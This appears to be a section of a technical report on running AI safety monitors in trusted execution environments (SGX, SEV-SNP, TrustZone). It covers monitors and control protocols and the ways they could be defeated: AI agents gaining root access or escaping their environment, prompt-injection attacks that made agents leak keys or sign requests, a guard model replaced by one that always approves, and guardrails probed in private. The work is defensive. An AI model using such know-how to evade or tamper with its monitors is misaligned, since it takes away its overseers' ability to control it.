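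All three main technologies have good open tooling. Developers can inspect and change Gramine, COCONUT-SVSM, OP-TEE and the Trusted Firmware projects. TrustZone development boards are also cheap, so Sakkinen's complaint does not apply to Arm. However, a monitor that works on a development board may still need the manufacturer's approval to run on a finished product.

The record on the speed of security updates is mixed. AMD released its server fix for StackWarp well before publication, but part of its fix for Mior was due only after publication. Intel (2026) disclosed a serious flaw in TDX on some Xeon 6 processors in August 2026 and released microcode at the same time. The flaw's CVE number dates from 2025, which suggests someone reported it months earlier. TrustZone has no common schedule for fixes, so for a robot or industrial controller that will run for ten years, the maker's update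 commitment matters more than the age of the architecture.

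## Choosing for cloud, server and edge

Five questions settle most choices between SGX, SEV-SNP and TrustZone. They work best in this order:

1. Who is the attacker?
2. Does someone outside need to verify which monitor is running?
3. How much memory does the monitor need?
4. Must it be able to stop a device by itself?
5. How long will it stay in service?

The first question is who the attacker is, because the answer can make the other questions irrelevant. If the attacker owns the server and can physically open it, neither server SGX nor SEV-SNP is enough, and the team has to decide who guards the machine before it compares processors. If the attacker is an AI agent that might gain root access to the machine it runs on, moving the monitor to another machine may be enough, without any TEE.

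A server TEE is worth the extra work mainly when outside parties need to verify the computation. If only the company itself needs that assurance, it can rely on the signature checks that TrustZone devices normally perform at startup.

All three technologies can withhold a signature that a payment service requires, but only TrustZone can stop a device such as a motor after the main operating system has crashed or an attacker has taken it over.

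| Answer | SGX | SEV-SNP | TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls the host's software | Possible if fully updated | Possible if fully updated | Ruled out if the attacker also chooses the secure world's software |
| The attacker can open the machine | Server SGX ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if secrets leave the chip unencrypted |
| An outsider must verify the monitor | Ruled out on processors that support only EPID | Possible | Ruled out unless someone independent of the device's maker certifies the attestation key |
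| 100 MB of memory | Ruled out with a 96 MB EPC | Possible | Ruled out unless the maker enlarges the secure memory |
| 16 GB of memory | Ruled out on clients and on servers with a small EPC | Possible | Ruled out on typical devices |
| A graphics processor inside the protection | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| The monitor must stop a device without the host's help | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible if the board supports it |
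| Service beyond the early 2030s | Ruled out | Possible | Depends on the maker's updates |

Some combinations of requirements rule out all three technologies. For example, a 16 GB guard model that must halt a motor while offline is too large for TrustZone, and neither SGX nor SEV-SNP can guarantee that it runs in time. The team then has to split the monitor into parts and choose a technology for each.

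### Cloud: a rented guard model

A company rents a server for the 16 GB guard model and wants to verify the model remotely. It trusts the provider's physical security but worries about the provider's administrators and about intruders who reach the hypervisor. The company's tools require signed verdicts, so the guard model does not have to stop any device itself.

The best choice is a SEV-SNP virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode. Server SGX could hold the weights, but it would have to run the model on the CPU.

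*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of a language model in AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that depends on Amazon's hypervisor. The model had 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each. On four processor cores, it produced 1.84 tokens per second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside it. An uncompressed copy on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token explanation takes four and a half minutes, and the enclave accounts for only a small part of the delay.

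Omega, from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, is the closest published system to this recommendation. It runs AI agents and a language model on SEV-SNP with an H100. Each step of an agent's work took 7 per cent longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36 per cent longer than with containers, which are lighter but isolate programs less strongly. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, though Omega can reuse earlier results. The test model had the same number of parameters as the guard model but used about half the memory, so attesting the guard model might take around 30 seconds, a negligible delay for a monitor that runs for weeks.

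Intel TDX with the same kind of graphics processor is the strongest alternative. It would be the better choice if the provider has fully updated TDX machines available but cannot prove that its AMD machines have the fixes for Mior and the earlier attacks. The company should also prefer TDX if only the AMD service includes provider software that outsiders cannot check. If neither service meets these conditions, the company should not give the guard model a signing key.

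### Own server: an approval service

In the second case, a company runs the 4 MB rule checker on its own server as an approval service. An attacker has stolen an administrator's password and can run any software on the host, but cannot enter the server room.

A hand-written SGX enclave on a recent Xeon suits this service best. The checker needs little memory and few system calls, and the enclave keeps the Linux kernel out of its TCB. SGX also has the better recent record against software-only attacks. The company should run the service on a dedicated server, so that an AI agent that escapes its own environment does not immediately control the enclave's host.

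The main drawback of using SGX is that Intel will support it only into the early 2030s. Developers can make it easier to move the service to another TEE later by keeping the rules and the signature format independent of SGX, so that the tools that check signatures do not have to change.

The main alternative is a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that stores a key and signs on request without releasing it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* explains why AI developers need something like this. In early 2026, a malicious email caused OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, to leak private keys in under five minutes.

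An HSM would have kept the keys from leaking, but it signs whatever arrives through a valid session, including a request that an attacker planted in a document the agent read. The paper therefore puts several checks in front of the HSM. In 144 trials with three models that sometimes followed planted instructions, the attacks succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time without these checks and never with them.

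The protection came from comparing hashes of documents registered in advance and from asking a person about all others. The researchers also tested using a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's intention. When the attacker gave a substitute document a plausible name, the model approved it in all 60 trials. A team should therefore not let a language model alone decide what an approval service signs.

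The paper assumes that the operating system's kernel is sound, which is false in this case. The checks run as ordinary software, so an attacker with administrator rights could bypass them and have the HSM sign anything. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) similarly checks each AI tool call against a set of rules, and a key in an HSM signs the call only if it passes every rule. Its security argument likewise depends on the integrity of the signing process.

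An HSM would be the better choice if it could run the rule checks itself, because the administrator would have no unprotected software to bypass. A tamper-resistant HSM would also be better if the attacker might get into the server room. SEV-SNP would be a better choice than SGX if the service has to run well into the 2030s and the company cannot move it later.

### Edge: a controller that must stop a motor

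A robot or vehicle runs Linux and an AI planner on its main chip. The monitor has to stop an actuator, such as a motor or brake, even if the device is offline and an attacker controls Linux.

Of the three technologies, only TrustZone suits an edge device that drives an actuator, provided the secure world controls the actuator's connection. In their drone experiments, Habeeb and Chen used a small secure operating system of about 28,000 lines, far fewer than Linux has. The secure system gives Linux and each protected program a fixed share of processor time. Protected programs can send Linux requests to transmit messages or store logs without waiting for a response. If Linux never responds, the protected monitor loses the log entry but still controls the drone.

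A microcontroller can do a simpler version of the same job. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, protected an anti-lock braking controller with TrustZone on a Cortex-M33. The controller tries to keep the wheel's slip, a measure of how much it skids, at a target value. An attacker who takes over the normal world can change the target or the controller's commands. The check works as follows:

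1. The secure world reads the sensor values and keeps its own copy of the controller's settings.
2. The controller in the normal world calculates its next output.
3. The secure world checks that the output arrived on time and that the slip is within its permitted range.
4. If either check fails, a second controller that the attacker cannot reach takes over the brakes.

The permitted range at time *t* is the target value plus or minus e^(−ωξt), where ω describes how quickly the braking system responds and ξ how strongly it damps oscillations. The range narrows over time because a healthy controller should bring the slip steadily closer to the target. Designers can calculate ω and ξ in advance and store them in the secure world.

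Calculating the range with a standard mathematical library took 490 microseconds, and looking it up in a prepared table took 15. Switching between TrustZone's two worlds added 12 microseconds in either case. The whole check therefore took 502 microseconds with the library, about 10 per cent of the controller's 5-millisecond cycle, and 27 microseconds with the table, about 0.5 per cent. A team with a slow microcontroller should use the table.

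The researchers then simulated a car braking from 35 to 5 metres per second.

| Attack | Stopping distance without the check | Time to detect the attack | Stopping distance with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.87 m | | 62.87 m |
| Target changed from 0.12 to 0.1 | 63.63 m | 0.88 s | 63.56 m |
| Target changed to 0.5 | 71.87 m | 0.29 s | 64.20 m |
| Target changed to 0.9 | 90.68 m | 0.18 s | 63.87 m |

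The check takes longest to detect the attacks that do the least harm. The timings come from a real board, but the distances come from a simulation with a simplified model of one wheel. Longari and colleagues also assume that messages from the vehicle's sensors are genuine, so an attacker who can falsify them could make a dangerous slip look normal.

A delay that is acceptable for brakes may be too long for a robot arm beside a person, because the arm can cause an injury in 0.3 seconds. The secure world should therefore also enforce fixed speed and force limits, which it can apply to each command before the arm moves.

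A separate safety microcontroller between the main computer and the actuator could do the same job, but only if it checks the commands it receives, which the autopilot board on Habeeb and Chen's drone did not do.

A separate board that checks the commands it receives is better than TrustZone on the main chip if the main board lacks a feature that TrustZone needs to keep control, such as a timer that Linux cannot block, or if the device's maker refuses access to the secure world. The separate board also keeps working if the main chip crashes or loses power, as long as it has its own power supply.

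### Operating conditions

The three recommendations hold only under certain conditions.

| | Cloud: SEV-SNP | Own server: SGX | Edge: TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum firmware | Fixes for every attack published up to November 2026, including the platform firmware for Mior that AMD planned for December | Latest microcode and board firmware, with a security version that Intel lists as current | Latest secure-world firmware; the device rejects older versions of all trusted applications |
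| Multithreading | Off | Off, or a processor without it | Rarely present on these chips |
| Physical custody | The provider's data centre, with proof of location if available | A locked room that the server's administrators cannot enter alone | Debug ports closed; signing keys in memory on the chip |
| Attestation | Exact launch digest, debug mode off, memory check completed, graphics processor verified | Exact measurement, debug mode off | Only if the owner has to convince an outsider |
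| Updates | An agreed deadline after each advisory | The same deadline, and a plan to leave SGX before support ends | A written commitment from the maker for the device's working life |

Turning off multithreading prevents StackWarp on AMD servers and spying from the same core on SGX servers. This reduces the server's capacity, but the rule checker needs so little computing power that the loss hardly matters.

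Updates are hardest at the edge. A server can restart while a second copy of the monitor takes over, but a vehicle must not restart its brake monitor while moving. The maker should therefore install updates only when the actuator is in a safe state, and keep the previous version until the new one has started properly. After that, the device has to raise the minimum version it accepts, or an attacker could reinstall the old one.

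### When a separate machine is enough

In each of these cases, the team could run the monitor on an ordinary second computer instead of in a TEE. Almost all the software attacks on SGX and SEV-SNP start from the machine that runs the monitor, where the attacker might change the page tables, lower the voltage or run code on the same core. An AI agent with root access to a different machine can do none of this. It can only send messages to the monitor, and the developers can restrict those messages to a single, simple format.

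The second computer has no protection against its own administrators. If the company runs its own server, the second computer would not help if the stolen password worked on both machines. The company would first have to appoint different administrators, or at least use separate accounts, and make sure no shared management system can install software on both.

Ordinary separation is the better choice if three conditions hold:

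- The attacker has no administrator rights on the second machine.
- Nobody outside the company needs proof of what runs there.
- The company can keep the second machine up to date.

It needs no special processor, and its security does not depend on how quickly AMD or Intel repairs a flaw in its isolation features.

An outside auditor can take separation further by running the rule checker on its own server. The company sends each command over the network and gets back a signature or a refusal. The signing key never reaches the company's premises, so the company gains nothing by forging an attestation report or attaching an interposer to its own server. For a 4 MB rule checker that handles one command at a time, this provides stronger separation than any TEE the company could run itself.

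However, the auditor would then see every command and have to keep the service running day and night. A TEE is more useful when the company cannot let its data leave or the auditor cannot run a dependable service. Both conditions are more likely with the guard model, which reads whole conversations and needs an expensive server.

### Combined designs

The rule checker and the guard model suit different technologies, so a team can run the checker in a small SGX enclave and the guard model in a larger SEV-SNP virtual machine. The enclave holds the signing key and signs a command only if the guard model has returned "allow" and the command passes the fixed rules.

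An attacker who takes over the guard model's virtual machine can then falsify its verdicts but cannot steal the key or bypass the fixed rules, such as a maximum payment. For example, a hospital might let the guard model judge the wording of an AI agent's emails, while the enclave allows emails only to addresses on an approved list.

Schambach and colleagues use a similar division in their system, which gives secrets only to a program that has passed attestation. A component in the large virtual machine's kernel measures the AI program, and a small attestation service in its own TEE compares the result with the users' policy. The service also allows only one copy of the virtual machine.

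The researchers measured no overhead from their program-level protection compared with a TDX virtual machine that already used a confidential graphics processor. Their threat model includes attackers who probe the memory, but attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop have since shown that TDX does not withstand such probing. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, which makes the software the system uses.

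If a hostile host forges the large TEE's attestation of the guard model, it can replace the model with a program that always answers "allow", and the small TEE will accept that program's verdicts. The fixed rules therefore have to be strict enough to prevent the worst outcomes without the guard model.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit independently on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can choose which evidence to trust. A team could run the guard model the same way, with one copy on AMD hardware and one on Intel, and require both to approve each command. To get a harmful command through, an attacker would have to compromise both copies or find wording that the model wrongly approves.

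But this doubles the cost, and a break in either TEE would expose the conversations. The arrangement suits a monitor whose verdicts matter more than keeping the conversations secret.

**A TrustZone gate with rules from a server.** A robot cannot hold the guard model, but a larger system elsewhere can prepare rules for a small checker on the robot:

1. A rule service runs in a server TEE. The auditor verifies it and gives it a key for signing rule lists.
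2. The service signs each list together with a version number and an expiry date.
3. Linux on the robot downloads the list and passes it to the secure world, which checks the signature and rejects any version older than the last one it accepted.
4. While the robot is offline, the secure world keeps using its latest list. When the list expires, it switches to stricter built-in limits, such as a low maximum speed.

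A compromised Linux system cannot alter a list, but it can withhold a new one, so the secure world needs a clock that Linux cannot set back. Otherwise, the old list will never expire. Built-in limits should also restrict what any list can permit, in case an attacker compromises the server. Habeeb and Chen's drone already does part of this. Its protected route planner receives goals from a ground station over an encrypted connection and continues safely if the connection fails. Attesting the ground station would let an auditor check where those goals come from.

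### Published guardrail and audit systems

Researchers have begun to build the kinds of oversight that these designs describe, though often on other platforms.

| System | Platform | What the evidence or check covers | Measured overhead | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Guardrail program, input and response | 25 to 38 per cent in response time | The guard model itself ran elsewhere |
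| Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Model, test program, test data and result | About twice the cost of the same processor without a TEE | Slow; compressed model |
| Omega | SEV-SNP and H100 | Platform, model, agent, input and output | 7 per cent per step over ordinary virtual machines | Prototype lacks privilege levels and trusted startup |
| Schambach and colleagues | TDX and H200 | Virtual machine, graphics processor and AI program | 35 to 63 per cent in throughput | Excludes side channels |
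| Longari and colleagues | TrustZone on Cortex-M33 | Controller's behaviour, with no evidence for outsiders | 27 or 502 microseconds per cycle | Sensors trusted; braking only simulated |

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk to users that an AI agent's developer may advertise a safety filter, or guardrail, and then not run it. In the proposed system, a public program containing the guardrail starts in a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads a private agent into this program, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail. With each response, the TEE can sign the program's measurement together with a hash of the input and the response.

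Creating this proof takes about 100 milliseconds, and a user can check it offline in about 5. In a series of tests, the check detected every change the researchers made to the guardrail's code, the proof or the response. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they do not test whether an attacker could break into the TEE.

The content filter, Llama Guard 3, has 8 billion parameters, like the guard model in the cloud case. It ran on an outside service that the program called over the internet. The proof therefore covered the call to the filter but not the filter's weights, and a user still had to trust the company that ran it. To avoid this, the filter has to run inside the protected area, which in practice requires a confidential graphics processor.

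The filter also identified only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against it in private until a harmful response gets through. The agent could also attack the guardrail, since both run inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text, such as instructions for a language model, and not as executable code.

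The TEE server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary server running the same agent, mainly because the TEE needed a machine with more memory. For a small chatbot, that is still only $0.19 per hour.

Schnabl and colleagues use a TEE to prove the result of a safety test. The model's developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to the TEE, which keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the model, the test program, the questions and the score. Later, a user can receive evidence that an answer came from the model that received that score.

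The experiment used a compressed model because the full one needed too much memory. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. Part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the two could process at once. The trusted execution environment can prove that someone compressed a particular model correctly, but not that the compressed copy behaves like the original, so an auditor who wants to know how safe the original is should test it directly.

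Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but the prices in their paper, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect an overhead of as little as five times with a confidential graphics processor, which would make regular audits much more practical.

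Omega comes closest to a complete system for supervising agents. Its rules can limit an agent to certain files and tools, allow only one purchase per task, or require the user's permission for a transfer. The agents cannot reach the policy engine, and many agents can share one virtual machine, which avoids the limit on how many protected virtual machines a server can run.

The prototype does not yet use SEV-SNP's privilege levels to separate the agents from the policy engine. The researchers estimate from a separate measurement that doing so would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, so speed is no obstacle, but nobody has shown that the separation would stop a hostile agent. Looking at the whole field, Forough and colleagues consider several of the hardware features ready for specific uses, but find no widely established framework that protects an AI agent from end to end.
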